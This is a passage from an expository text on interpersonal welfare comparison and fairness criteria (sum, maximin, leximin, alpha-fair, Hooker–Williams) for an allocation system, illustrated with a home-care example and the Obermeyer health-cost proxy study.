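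Greaves and Lederman point out that an allocator must compare welfare between people, because the usual social welfare functions presuppose comparisons of levels or of differences. They also think some comparisons are plainly true, such as that a well-off donor who gives five dollars to a malaria charity loses much less welfare than a child can expect to gain from better access to a mosquito net. Economists have tried to avoid such judgements by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers in money. According to Greaves and Lederman, this only hides the comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor.

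Comparing welfare between people is hardest for those who measure it by preferences. A's preferences rank the allocations by how good they are for A, and B's do the same for B, but the two rankings have no common scale. Hedonists can at least look for similar brain states, and objective-list theorists can compare people's circumstances.

### Would you rather be A or B?

John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow tried to compare welfare between people using extended preferences. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another situation, where each person's tastes are part of the description. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Someone can prefer being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Because a single ranking covers both people,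 it has the structure needed to compare their welfare.

If everyone had the same extended preferences, the authority could take welfare comparisons from the shared ranking. Harsanyi and Arrow thought that everyone did, provided the descriptions were full enough. Arrow suggested putting everything that affects a person's satisfaction on the list of goods, including both the wine and the ability to enjoy it. Everyone should then get the same utility from the same list.

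Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives a counterexample from his own life. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He expects that a financial adviser would say the opposite. He prefers the academic's life because he cares about knowledge now, though he knows he would not care much about it if he were a financial adviser.

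Harsanyi answered such cases by pointing to the causes of preferences, such as upbringing and genes. He argued that anyone exposed to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences, so people will rank lives in the same way once the description of each life includes those causes.

Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about, and he shows the mistake with a small formula. Suppose that your preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on your age, t:

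U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

When c is greater than e, U rises with t. It would be wrong to conclude that you like getting older, because multiplying the formula by 100/t gives

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At every age, V ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as U does, yet V falls with age whenever e is greater than 1. Age determines which preferences you have, but neither formula shows whether you like being a given age. Similarly, a universal law that predicts everyone's preferences from their causes would not mean that everyone has the same preferences.

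Differences between people's extended preferences lead to a further problem, which Greaves and Lederman set out in general terms. In the home-care example, A and B both prefer P to Q. Set aside the numbers in the table, since the aim is to derive such numbers. Suppose that everyone would rather be A under Q than B under P, and would also rather be B under Q than A under P. Four comparisons follow:

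- A is better off under P than under Q, because A prefers P.
- A under Q is better off than B under P, because everyone would rather be A under Q.
- B is better off under P than under Q, because B prefers P.
- B under Q is better off than A under P, because everyone would rather be B under Q.

These comparisons form a circle, so no ranking of welfare can fit all of them. Each person's own preferences are consistent. A, for example, would most like to be B under Q, then A under P, then A under Q, and would least like to be B under P. But he disagrees with B about which allocation is better for B.

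Harsanyi ruled this out by requiring everyone to accept each person's preferences about their own life. Greaves and Lederman find no good argument for the requirement. Someone who prefers academic life may think so little of a banker's values that she wants them to go unsatisfied if she ever comes to hold them.

If people's extended preferences differ, the authority has to combine them into one ranking. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this brings back a problem like Arrow's. Matthew Adler proposed a rule under which one position counts as at least as good as another only when everybody's extended preferences agree that it is. This rule avoids dictatorship, but it leaves most comparisons undecided when preferences vary widely. Greaves and Lederman think the most promising rules violate Independence, although they doubt for other reasons that the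 whole approach can succeed.

Broome has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, but he denies that extended preferences are the basis for doing so. An authority persuaded by him would have to say what it is comparing, such as pain or the ability to leave the house, and openly defend that as a moral choice. Robbins thought economists were making such choices without admitting it.

### Partial comparability

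The authority may know something about how C's points relate to A's without knowing the exact rate. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had mostly considered either full comparability or none, although many everyday judgements need something in between. In his best-known example, Nero sets fire to Rome, and we can be confident that his pleasure did not outweigh the losses of all the other Romans, even without an exact rate for converting one into the other.

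Sen's method is to consider every conversion rate that the authority cannot rule out, and to rank one allocation above another only if its total welfare is higher at all of them. In the home-care example, let k be the number of A's or B's points that one of C's points is worth. Assume for now that zero means the same level of welfare for all three clients. The total is then 150 + 10k under P, 90 + 30k under Q, 120 + 20k under R and 50 + 25k under S. The choices change with k as follows.

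| Value of k | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | P | Q | R |
| From 2 to 3 | P | R | R |
| From 3 to 5 | Q | R | R |
| Above 5 | Q | P | R |

(At each boundary, the criterion whose choice changes has a tie.)

If the authority knows that k lies between 1 and 2, the sum criterion picks P for every k in that range. Maximin picks Q for every k below 2, and Q ties with R when k is exactly 2. The authority therefore does not need a more precise comparison under either criterion.

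If k may be as high as 4, the sum criterion does not determine whether P or Q is best. R is never the sole winner, but it cannot be ranked against P or Q, because its total is between theirs whichever of them is higher. S is still ruled out because Q has a higher total at every value of k. Maximin now does not determine whether Q or R is best.

For the sum criterion, the authority then only needs to know whether k is above or below 3, which is a much narrower question than how C's welfare compares with A's. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, studied this kind of question in general and showed, under his assumptions, how to characterise the least comparison needed to rank two given social states.

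Uncertainty about the zero point affects the criteria differently. Suppose k is 1, but C may be better off than her score suggests by the same amount d under every allocation. As before, adding a constant does not change which allocation the sum criterion picks. Maximin still picks Q if d is below 20, but it picks R if d is between 20 and 40, and P if d is above 40. An authority that wants to apply maximin should therefore focus on measuring how badly off people are, while one that applies the sum should focus on measuring how much they gain.

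How hard it is to narrow the range depends on where the doubt comes from. If it comes from two offices using different forms, they can assess some of the same clients with both forms and compare the scores. This will not help if the doubt is about whether C feels pain more intensely than A.

### Common scales in practice

Most authorities want a single number for each person, so they adopt a rule that puts everyone on one scale. Each such rule assumes an answer to how one person's welfare compares with another's, which Robbins thought science could not determine. The same difficulty arises when an authority weighs moral theories that use different scales.

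One simple way to compare welfare between people is to give everyone an equal point budget. Each person distributes 100 points among the options, and the option with the most points wins. The moral assumption is that everyone has the same total amount at stake. Someone whose health depends on the decision gets no more points than someone who will hardly notice it.

The outcome can also depend on options that have no chance of winning. Suppose A, B and C distribute their points in proportion to the original welfare numbers. P gets about 84 points, R gets 82, Q gets 79 and S gets 54, so P wins. If S is removed, C can move the 29 points she had put on it to the other options, while A and B have only 11 and 14 to move. Q then gets 100.5 points, R gets 100 and P gets 99.5, so the authority chooses Q.

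Range normalisation, the 0-to-1 scale that failed earlier when the estimate for S changed, has the same weakness. Hall and colleagues show why with an example of two people and three options. The costs to the two people, where lower is better, are (2, 4) for option x, (4, 2) for y and (3, 3) for z. Each person's costs have a range of 2. Dividing each cost by that range and adding the results gives 2/2 + 4/2 = 3 for x and 4/2 + 2/2 = 3 for y, so x and y tie.

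If only z changes, to (1, 8), the first person's costs run from 1 to 4, a range of 3, and the second person's from 2 to 8, a range of 6. The total for x becomes 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3, and the total for y becomes 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3. Option x now wins, although the costs of x and y are the same as before, so range normalisation breaks Independence. This happens because z is now so bad for the second person that each unit of her cost counts half as much as a unit of the first person's.

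Economists call the sum of such normalised utilities relative utilitarianism, and several have derived it from axioms. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, recall that Arrow called it "extremely unsatisfactory" because it depends on options that are worse for everyone than some alternative. Their measure uses only undominated options, those for which no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. It sets each person's lowest utility among these options to 0 and the highest to 1.

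In the home-care example, this removes the influence of S, because all three clients are better off under Q than under S. A's welfare then runs from 50 to 90, B's from 40 to 60 and C's from 10 to 30. P scores 2, R scores 1.5 and Q scores 1, and changing S doesn't affect these scores as long as S remains dominated. But the method still relies on a strong moral assumption. A and B each get a full point for their favourite, P, and C gets a full point for hers, Q, so the choice between P and Q becomes a majority vote. C would lose by the same margin even if P left her in agony, because the method ignores the size of the difference between each client's best and worst outcomes.

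Health economists use a scale with fixed endpoints. They calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. To find the weights, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given condition. Someone who answers six gives the condition a weight of 0.6. Adding a new option does not change anybody's score, because the endpoints do not depend on which options are available.

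QALYs rest on the moral assumption that a year in full health is worth the same for everyone. Authorities also have to decide whose answers to use when setting the weights. Members of the public who imagine using a wheelchair may give that condition a lower weight than wheelchair users do. A low weight makes curing the condition look more valuable, but it makes extending the life of someone who has it look less valuable. QALYs also leave out much of what home care is for, such as company, unless it affects people's answers to the health questions.

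Equivalent income takes more account of individual preferences. It is the income that would leave a person exactly as well off as she is now if she also had some reference level of other goods, such as full health. Suppose a frail client has an income of 30,000 dollars and would find 18,000 with full health just as good. Her equivalent income is 18,000. A neighbour in full health with 24,000 counts as better off, although he has less money. The method assumes that two people in full health with the same income are equally well off, however differently they feel about their lives. The result also depends on the reference level chosen, and the client has to know her own trade-offs well enough to say how much income she would give up for full health.

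Systems that learn from choices may adopt a common scale that nobody chose. In the choice model described earlier, the programmer can estimate only β multiplied by U from the data, and has to fix β to obtain U. If β is set to 1 for everyone, a client who picks the better of two options 88% of the time appears to have twice as much at stake as one who does so 73% of the time. The second client may care just as much but be tired or confused. An allocator that added up these estimates would be poorly suited to a service that looks after people with dementia, because it would give less weight to people who have trouble making decisions.

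### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy can be useful without equaling true welfare. Hall and colleagues call a proxy consistent if it ranks allocations the same way as people's true welfare does, for every criterion that the chosen kind of comparison allows. A proxy meets this standard if it differs from true welfare only by a transformation that leaves those criteria's rankings unchanged. These transformations are the rescalings already listed for each kind of comparison. Under the product criterion, the proxy can also raise everyone's gains to the same power.

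Suppose the questionnaire ignores the daily visits from B's daughter, which are worth 20 points to B under every allocation. This error doesn't affect how the sum criterion ranks allocations, because it doesn't change the differences between them. It can affect the maximin ranking, because B may look worse off than someone who actually has lower welfare. If instead the daughter visits less when the authority sends more help, the size of the error depends on the allocation, and the sum criterion can also rank allocations wrongly.

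These conditions ensure that every ranking is right, so they are stricter than a single decision requires. The earlier calculations with k and d show that maximin can still choose Q when C's scores are somewhat wrong. But an authority that has checked only today's four allocations cannot assume that the proxy will work for next month's.

In the solar power example, the grid operator does not know exactly how much a household loses when it must cut its output. The loss depends on how the household uses its own power and how much it values the money from selling the rest. Hall and colleagues show that the operator can apply the product criterion by measuring only exports if the benchmark is the point where the household exports nothing. Above that point, the household's true gain is proportional to its exports. Differences in this rate between households do not affect the result under the product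 criterion.

If no proxy meets the condition, Hall and colleagues suggest improving the proxy, choosing a different criterion or benchmark, or assuming that less about people's welfare is comparable. The last two options deserve some caution. An authority that wants to help the worst off may find that its data support only the product criterion. This gives it a reason to collect better data, but not a moral reason to stop caring about the worst off.

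The best-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues reported it in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. A hospital used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs for a program of extra attention from nurses and other staff. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically.

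At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients generated on average about 1,800 dollars less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced the disparity by 84%.

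Even a rule that only puts the sickest first needs a proxy that rises with illness in the same way for everyone. Spending rose with illness in both groups, but equally sick people in the two groups had different levels of spending. More accurate predictions of spending would not have solved this problem. Random measurement error is a different problem because it does not consistently favour one group. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it counts mild and severe conditions equally and includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If poorer access to care also means fewer diagnoses, the true gap was larger than the study found.

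### When people report their own welfare

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems but gives them a reason to misreport their welfare. In the home-care example, C could multiply the numbers she reports by 4, so that the sum criterion selects Q instead of P and her true welfare rises from 10 to 30.

Under maximin, understating one's welfare is the better tactic. If A reported a tenth of his true welfare, his numbers would be 9, 5, 7 and 2.5 under P, Q, R and S. He would appear to be the worst-off client in every case, so maximin would choose P, where his reported number is highest. His true welfare would be 90 instead of 50, and C's would fall from 30 to 10, so a rule meant to protect the worst off would harm her to help the client who needs it least.

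Such rescaling does not change the ranking under the product criterion, so neither trick works, but subtler misreporting still can. For example, C could report 1 instead of 10 under P and 5 instead of 20 under R, and answer truthfully about Q and S. The product for R would drop from 70,000 to 17,500, and Q would win with 60,000.

An equal point budget limits how much anyone can exaggerate, but people can still concentrate their points. If C puts all 100 on Q while A and B answer honestly, Q wins easily. If A and B respond by putting all their points on P, P wins by 200 to 100, and the points no longer show how much each client cares.

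No choice of criterion removes the problem entirely. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options could win and people may have any preferences over them, every rule that never rewards a false report is a dictatorship. The theorem covers rules that don't use chance or payments. Payments can make honesty worthwhile in some settings, but they suit home care poorly because what clients can pay depends on their wealth.

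Hall and colleagues recommend measured proxies partly because nobody can misreport them, and note that regulators often require objective and verifiable criteria. But the hospital's spending figures were also measured, and relying on them misled the hospital even though nobody lied. Assessors who visit clients at home can check some claims and may also notice when a proud client plays down her difficulties.

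Another option is to ask for less information. Under random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order, and each picks the best remaining item. Nobody gains by lying, because a false choice only gets that person something worse. Using their measure, Gonczarowski and Segev found that no other truthful method based only on people's rankings can reduce the worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%. Random serial dictatorship suits flats or school places better than hours of care, and it does not follow any of the four welfare criteria, since the first person to choose may already be the best off.

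## Stating the criterion exactly

Suppose the home-care authority has welfare numbers that it trusts and tells its programmer to use "leximax". *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) uses this word for the rule called leximin here, which maximizes the worst-off person's welfare first. *Is Maximin egalitarian?* (Barrett, 2018) uses it for the opposite rule, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person. The welfare of A, B and C is 90, 60 and 10 under P, 50, 40 and 30 under Q, 70, 50 and 20 under R, and 25 each under S. The programmer would therefore choose Q under Chen and Hooker's definition and P under Barrett's. More familiar names, such as "maximin" and "egalitarian", are similarly ambiguous.

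### Maximin, leximin and the difference principle

Definitions of maximin differ on how to rank two allocations with the same lowest welfare level. Some treat the two as equally good, which allows the system to withhold help from A even when giving it would not make C worse off. Barrett leaves the question open, so the authority can add a tie-break without departing from maximin. The best-known tie-break is leximin.

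In decision theory, "maximin" also names a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls this rule and the criterion for distributing goods "two very different things". A programmer who confused them might protect the service against the worst possible staff shortage without doing anything specific to help C. Some well-known objections apply only to the rule for uncertainty. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, notes that anyone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. This is a good reason not to use the rule for personal decisions, but it does not show how to divide care between three people.

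Rawls's difference principle is narrower than maximin. It compares people's shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than their welfare. If A were the poorest of the three clients, the difference principle could treat him as the worst off, even though he has 90 points of welfare under P. As Barrett notes, the principle also applies only to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, and Rawls ranks it below his principles of equal liberty and fair opportunity.

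The principle also has two common readings, and *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021) mentions both. One is that inequalities should benefit the less fortunate, and the other is that maximin should rank the allocations. Suppose we apply both to welfare and compare each allocation with the equal allocation S. The first reading is a pass-fail test. It rules out P and R, because they leave C with less than 25, and allows both Q and S. Only the second reading requires the system to choose Q.

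Rawls did not intend maximin for decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote in 1974. Harsanyi quotes this remark in a postscript and calls it an inept defence. When a country decides whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, the choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi asks how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply to it.

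He is right that the number of people cannot matter in itself, but there is a better reason for the restriction. Suppose two people depend on both a care service and a transport service. Each service can give each person 25 points of welfare, or it can give 20 to one and 60 to the other. The person who would get 20 from the care service would get 60 from the transport service. If each service follows maximin separately, both choose the even split, and each person gets 50 points in total. The uneven splits would have given each person 80.

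The important factor is therefore how much of people's welfare a decision covers. A home-care allocator's decisions cover only part of their welfare, however many clients it serves. The authority may still have good reasons to use maximin, but it cannot rely on Rawls's reasons without further argument.

### What "egalitarian" could mean

In computer science and operations research, "the egalitarian rule" usually means maximin, so an authority that asked for an egalitarian system could get one that chooses Q. Many egalitarian philosophers hold instead that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. A system designed only to reduce such inequality would choose S.

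Derek Parfit described another view, the priority view. Its supporters, known as prioritarians, think that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. They do not care about gaps between people as such. For a prioritarian, giving C one extra point when she has 10 and the others have 90 and 60 is as valuable as giving it to her when all three have 10, because she is equally badly off in both cases. For an egalitarian, the cases differ because the point reduces inequality in the first and creates it in the second.

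A prioritarian can score an allocation by applying a function g to each person's welfare and adding up the results, where g rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. The result depends on the choice of g, since the square root of welfare leads to P, the logarithm to R and −1/w to Q. Parfit acknowledged that the priority view "does not tell us how much priority" to give, in a passage that Nebel and Stefansson quote in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*.

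Egalitarians also have to decide how to measure inequality. Barrett compares two people who have 1 and 5 with two who have 10 and 20. The first pair is more equal by difference (4 against 10), but the second is more equal by ratio (5 to 1 against 2 to 1). Intermediate measures take both into account.

The Gini index is a relative measure. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, define it as the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people, divided by the number of people times their total welfare:

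G = Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (n × Σ wᵢ), where the sum on top counts each pair once.

For P, the gaps are 30, 50 and 80, so G = 160 / (3 × 160) = 1/3. The index is about 0.24 for R, 1/9 for Q and 0 for S. Chen and Hooker object that measures of this kind give no particular priority to people who are badly off, so moving wealth between millionaires can count for as much as helping the very poor.

The best-known objection to equality is that it can favour levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. In Hall and colleagues' example, a system that minimises the Gini index levels down by picking costs of 3 and 3 over costs of 1 and 2. Such a system would also rank Q below an allocation that cut A and B from 50 and 40 points to 30 each, although C would gain nothing.

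Many egalitarians reply that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall, because equality is only one of their values. That is reasonable, but anyone who holds this view should not tell a system simply to minimise inequality. They have to specify what else counts and by how much. Eisenhandler and Tzur's formula, which Chen and Hooker discuss, multiplies total welfare by 1 − G. It gives a score of about 107 for each of P, Q and R, and 75 for S. The score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, so levelling down always lowers it.

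Some people value equality for its effects. For example, clients may resent a neighbour who gets many more hours. Resentment lowers people's welfare, so an authority that worries about it can include it in the welfare measure and does not need an equality criterion to address it.

### The case for maximin

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. In Chen and Hooker's outline of his argument, each person must be able to accept the choice rationally after learning who they are. Someone who turns out to be the worst off could accept it only if every other policy would have left somebody even worse off. C, who has 10 points under P, could object that nobody has less than 30 under Q. If the authority chose Q, it could tell the worst-off person that every alternative would leave someone with less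 than she has.

A more formal argument starts from Peter Hammond's equity condition, described earlier, under which a better-off person's loss never outweighs a worse-off person's gain as long as the first person remains better off. Hammond showed that this condition leads to leximin if the ranking is complete and consistent, covers all possible allocations, treats people anonymously and respects the strong Pareto principle.

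Three steps from P to Q show how the argument works.

| Step | A | B | C | Reason the step is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at P | 90 | 60 | 10 | |
| B loses 25, C gains 19 | 90 | 35 | 29 | Equity |
| A loses 45, C gains 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 29.5 | Equity |
| Everyone gains | 50 | 40 | 30 | Pareto principle |

The first two steps don't make things worse, and the third makes them better, so Q must rank above P. Anyone who rejects maximin will probably object to the second equity step, which takes 45 points from A to give C half a point.

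Tungodden and Vallentyne (2004), in *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism*, start from equality instead. They consider the view that we should promote equality except where this conflicts with the Pareto principle. Barrett sets out a version of their argument with five premises:

- The ranking applies to every possible distribution of welfare, including those that are not feasible.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
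- If someone gains and nobody loses, the result is better.
- If neither of two allocations is better by the Pareto principle, even after people swap places, the more equal one is better.
- A perfectly equal allocation is more equal than any other kind.

We can see why maximin follows by comparing Q and P with an imaginary allocation that gives everyone 20. Q is better than this allocation because everyone has more. The imaginary allocation is better than P because it is perfectly equal and C has less under P, even though A and B have more. Q is therefore better than P. The same reasoning works whenever the lowest level in one allocation is higher than the lowest level in another, because we can always choose an equal allocation that gives everyone an amount between the two.

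This looks like a strong argument, since none of the premises mentions the worst-off person. But Barrett shows that it fails once we say more about equality than the fifth premise does. He compares these two distributions among five people:

- 1.99, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.01
- 2, 2, 100, 1,000 and 10,000

The first is surely more equal, and neither is better by the Pareto principle, so the fourth premise ranks the first distribution higher. Maximin ranks the second higher, because its worst-off people have 2 instead of 1.99. The premises meant to support maximin therefore contradict it. Barrett proves that cases like this, which he calls "Maximin Failure", arise for any reasonable measure of equality. A measure can count as reasonable, for example, if it shows less inequality when someone gives welfare to a worse-off person without changing places with them.

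Egalitarians therefore have to give up one of the premises, and the authority cannot defend maximin as the natural compromise between equality and efficiency. Tungodden (2003), in *The value of equality*, notes that some egalitarian philosophers already denied that leximin was egalitarian. Barrett's result does not affect Rawls's argument about what the worst-off person could accept. The authority could also still defend Hammond's condition as a claim about priority, but it would then have to defend taking 45 points from A to give C half a point.

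### The case for the sum

The strongest formal argument for the sum is John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, follow standard expected utility theory, and that the authority's preferences do too. He also assumed that the authority is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, and prefers one to the other whenever everyone does. He proved that the authority must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

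The third premise means that the authority's score for a gamble depends only on each person's expected utility. Since the score and the expected utilities are all averages over the same possible outcomes, this can hold for every gamble only if an extra point of utility for a given person always adds the same amount to the score, however well off that person or anyone else is.

Equal weights also require assuming that people's scales are comparable and that each person counts equally. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a deeper objection, that numbers representing people's choices between gambles need not measure their welfare. A person's dislike of risk may reflect only caution, not how much more care would improve her life. Others reject the third premise, because people may all prefer a gamble that is certain to leave one of them very badly off.

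Harsanyi also had his own version of the veil of ignorance. Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C would expect about 53 points under P and 40 under Q, so they would choose P. Critics ask why people behind the veil should assume equal chances. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* replies to Lara Buchak, who uses a version of this assumption to defend a different form of utilitarianism, and argues that the assumption is untenable. Harsanyi's answer is that the assumption can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. Read this way, it does not depend on any view about probability, but people who think the worst off deserve extra weight will reject it.

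Harsanyi argues against maximin mainly by counterexample. In one case, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer, so the drug would extend his life by only a few months. According to Harsanyi, Rawls's principle requires the doctor to treat the patient with cancer because he is less fortunate.

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on how we measure welfare. Suppose we count only the time each patient has left, and that either would die now without the drug. Whoever gets the drug, the other patient has no time left, so maximin ranks the two choices equally. Under leximin, the tie is broken by how long the treated patient would live, so the drug goes to the otherwise healthy patient, who would live for decades. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the patient with cancer is worse off whatever the doctor does,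 for instance because his life as a whole has gone much worse.

His other main example avoids this problem. A society can use spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to study it, or to train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so under maximin he gets the training. Harsanyi adds that the principle would require this no matter how many people had to give up their education or how little the worst-off person gained. In the home-care service, maximin ranks 31 points for everyone above 90 each for A and B and 30 for C, even though A and B together lose 118 points and C gains only one.

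Rawls accepted such implications. He thought that favouring one person because this produces more satisfaction overall would treat the other merely as a means, which Kant's ethics forbids. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource he has no prior claim to does not treat him merely as a means. If it did, giving absolute priority to his trivial need would treat everyone else that way.

Maximizing the sum also has counterexamples, since it would allow C to fall from 90 points to 0 if 91 other clients each gained one point. Rawls objected that utilitarians fail to take the distinction between persons seriously. One person can sensibly accept pain today for a larger benefit tomorrow, but the other clients' gains don't compensate C.

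Harsanyi concedes that maximin and the sum agree in most everyday situations. He recommends maximin as an approximation in areas such as tax policy, because it requires less detailed comparisons between people. But an allocator that decides thousands of cases will eventually encounter some in which the two conflict.

### Criteria between the sum and maximin

The sum gives the worse off no priority and leximin gives them absolute priority, as Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne note in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Most people would probably want something in between. Nebel and Stefansson report that most theorists now find leximin too extreme but have said surprisingly little about how much priority to give instead.

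Engineers often use the alpha-fair family, which has a single parameter, α. For positive welfare numbers, the score is

F = Σ wᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1, and F = Σ log wᵢ if α = 1.

These criteria rank allocations the same way as the power means described earlier, with α = 1 − q. Chen and Hooker explain α as a rate of exchange. If one person has wⱼ and a worse-off person has wᵢ, a small gain for the worse-off person makes up for a loss to the other that is (wⱼ/wᵢ)^α times as large. Under P, A has nine times as much as C, which gives the following rates.

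| α | Criterion | A's loss that one point for C offsets | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 1 | P |
| 0.5 | | 3 | P |
| 1 | Product | 9 | R |
| 2 | | 81 | Q |
| Towards infinity | Maximin | No limit | Q |

(The rates hold for small changes starting from P.)

The choice switches from P to R at an α of about 0.7, and from R to Q at about 1.4.

Hooker and Williams developed a different kind of compromise in 2012, which Chen and Hooker describe. It has a threshold, Δ, measured in points of welfare. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged. If m is the lowest welfare level, the formula is equivalent to

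F = m + Σ max(wᵢ, m + Δ), where the sum covers everyone except one worst-off person.

People more than Δ above the lowest level count at their actual level, as under the sum criterion. Everyone else counts as if they were exactly Δ above the lowest level, so raising that level by one point adds a point for each of them. The criterion is equivalent to the sum when Δ = 0 and to maximin when Δ is large enough.

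In the example, P scores 160 at any Δ up to 50. Q scores 90 + 2Δ once Δ is at least 20, so the two tie at Δ = 35. The system picks P below this point and Q above it. It never picks R, although the product criterion does. An authority that asks for "a compromise" could therefore get a different allocation depending on which family of criteria its programmer knows.

Chen and Hooker criticise the Hooker–Williams formula because it ignores the welfare of all disadvantaged people except the worst off. For example, if Δ is 35, cutting A and B to 30 points each does not change Q's score. Their alternative uses a series of formulas that account for the worst-off person, then the second worst off, and so on. It matches the sum when Δ is zero and leximin when Δ is very large.

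### What could justify a value of the parameter?

Chen and Hooker complain that α has no apparent meaning outside its formula, so nobody knows what value to choose. Weighted averages have the same problem. If the authority gives equal weight to total welfare and to the lowest level, P scores 85 and Q scores 75. If the programmer uses average welfare instead of the total, P scores about 32 and Q scores 35. A weight of one half therefore leads to P or Q depending on whether the programmer uses the total or the average, a choice the authority may never have discussed.

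Some people argue for α = 1 because it gives the solution that John Nash derived from axioms for bargaining. Chen and Hooker reply that his proof assumes we cannot compare welfare between people, but we need to make such comparisons to judge fairness. Bargaining arguments also take people's fallback positions as given, and an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result.

The authority can also ask officials or the public about particular cases and infer α from their answers. Someone who thinks that one point for a client at 10 is worth nine points for a client at 90 should choose α = 1. Because one answer determines α, and therefore every other comparison, the authority should ask several questions. Suppose an official thinks that a point for a client at 50 is worth two points for a client at 55, which sounds fairly moderate. That implies an α of about 7.3, which makes a point for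 a client at 10 worth more than eight million points for a client at 90. The official would have to revise the judgement or give up the alpha-fair family.

Δ is easier to discuss because its unit is a point of welfare. An authority can ask how far above the worst-off client someone must be before losing any claim to priority. This doesn't justify a particular value, though. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Δ should be 30 or 40, and the choice switches from P to Q between those values. For any family, the authority can start by finding the parameter values at which the choice changes. If everyone involved wants an α between 0.8 and 1.3, they can agree on R without settling the exact value.

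### What a written specification must settle

Once the authority has a formula, it still has to say what goes into it.

The authority must decide whose welfare counts. Suppose it includes B's daughter, who cares for him unpaid and has 8 points under all four allocations. Maximin then ranks P, Q, R and S equally, because the lowest level is always 8. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the other people's levels, starting with the lowest, and still picks Q. This is a strong practical reason to prefer leximin, because Chen and Hooker found that, in practice, limited resources often tightly constrain the benefits available to a few people.

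Another question is whether to apply the criterion to people's total welfare or to what they gain from the allocation. So far, all three clients have started from zero. Suppose instead that the numbers in the example are gains and that A, B and C would have 5, 10 and 60 points without care. Their totals would be 95, 70 and 70 under P and 55, 50 and 90 under Q. A system using maximin picks Q if it compares gains and P if it compares totals. A system using the sum picks P either way.

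Correcting for unequal starting points can also make a fairness rule impossible to satisfy. In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study a standard rule for items that cannot be split, under which nobody would prefer another person's share after one item is removed from it. Some allocation of all the items always satisfies this rule when everyone starts equal, but there may be none when the rule also counts people's starting levels.

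For example, suppose X starts at 10 and gains 10 from each hour of care, Y starts at 0 and gains 1 from each hour, and there are four hours to give. If Y gets all of them, X values three of those hours at 30, more than her own 10. If X gets even one hour, Y has at most 3 points and still envies X's starting level of 10. X and Y disagree about how many hours would make up for Y's worse start. Boehmer and Kreisel propose a weaker rule that a system can always satisfy.

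The specification must also say whether the criterion applies to persons or to groups, such as regions. If A and C live in one district and B in another, average welfare in the two districts is 50 and 60 under P, and 40 in both under Q. Maximin applied to these averages picks P, because C's 10 points are averaged with A's higher welfare.

The same weight can have opposite effects under different criteria. If the law gives C priority, a programmer might multiply her welfare by 4. As the rescaling example showed, this helps her under the sum but harms her under maximin, because it makes her look better off than she is. To give her priority under maximin, the programmer would have to divide her welfare instead.

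Finally, the authority needs a rule for breaking ties, such as drawing lots, because leximin ranks two allocations equally when people merely swap places between them. It should also decide how precise the numbers are, since a difference of a tenth of a point may be only measurement error.

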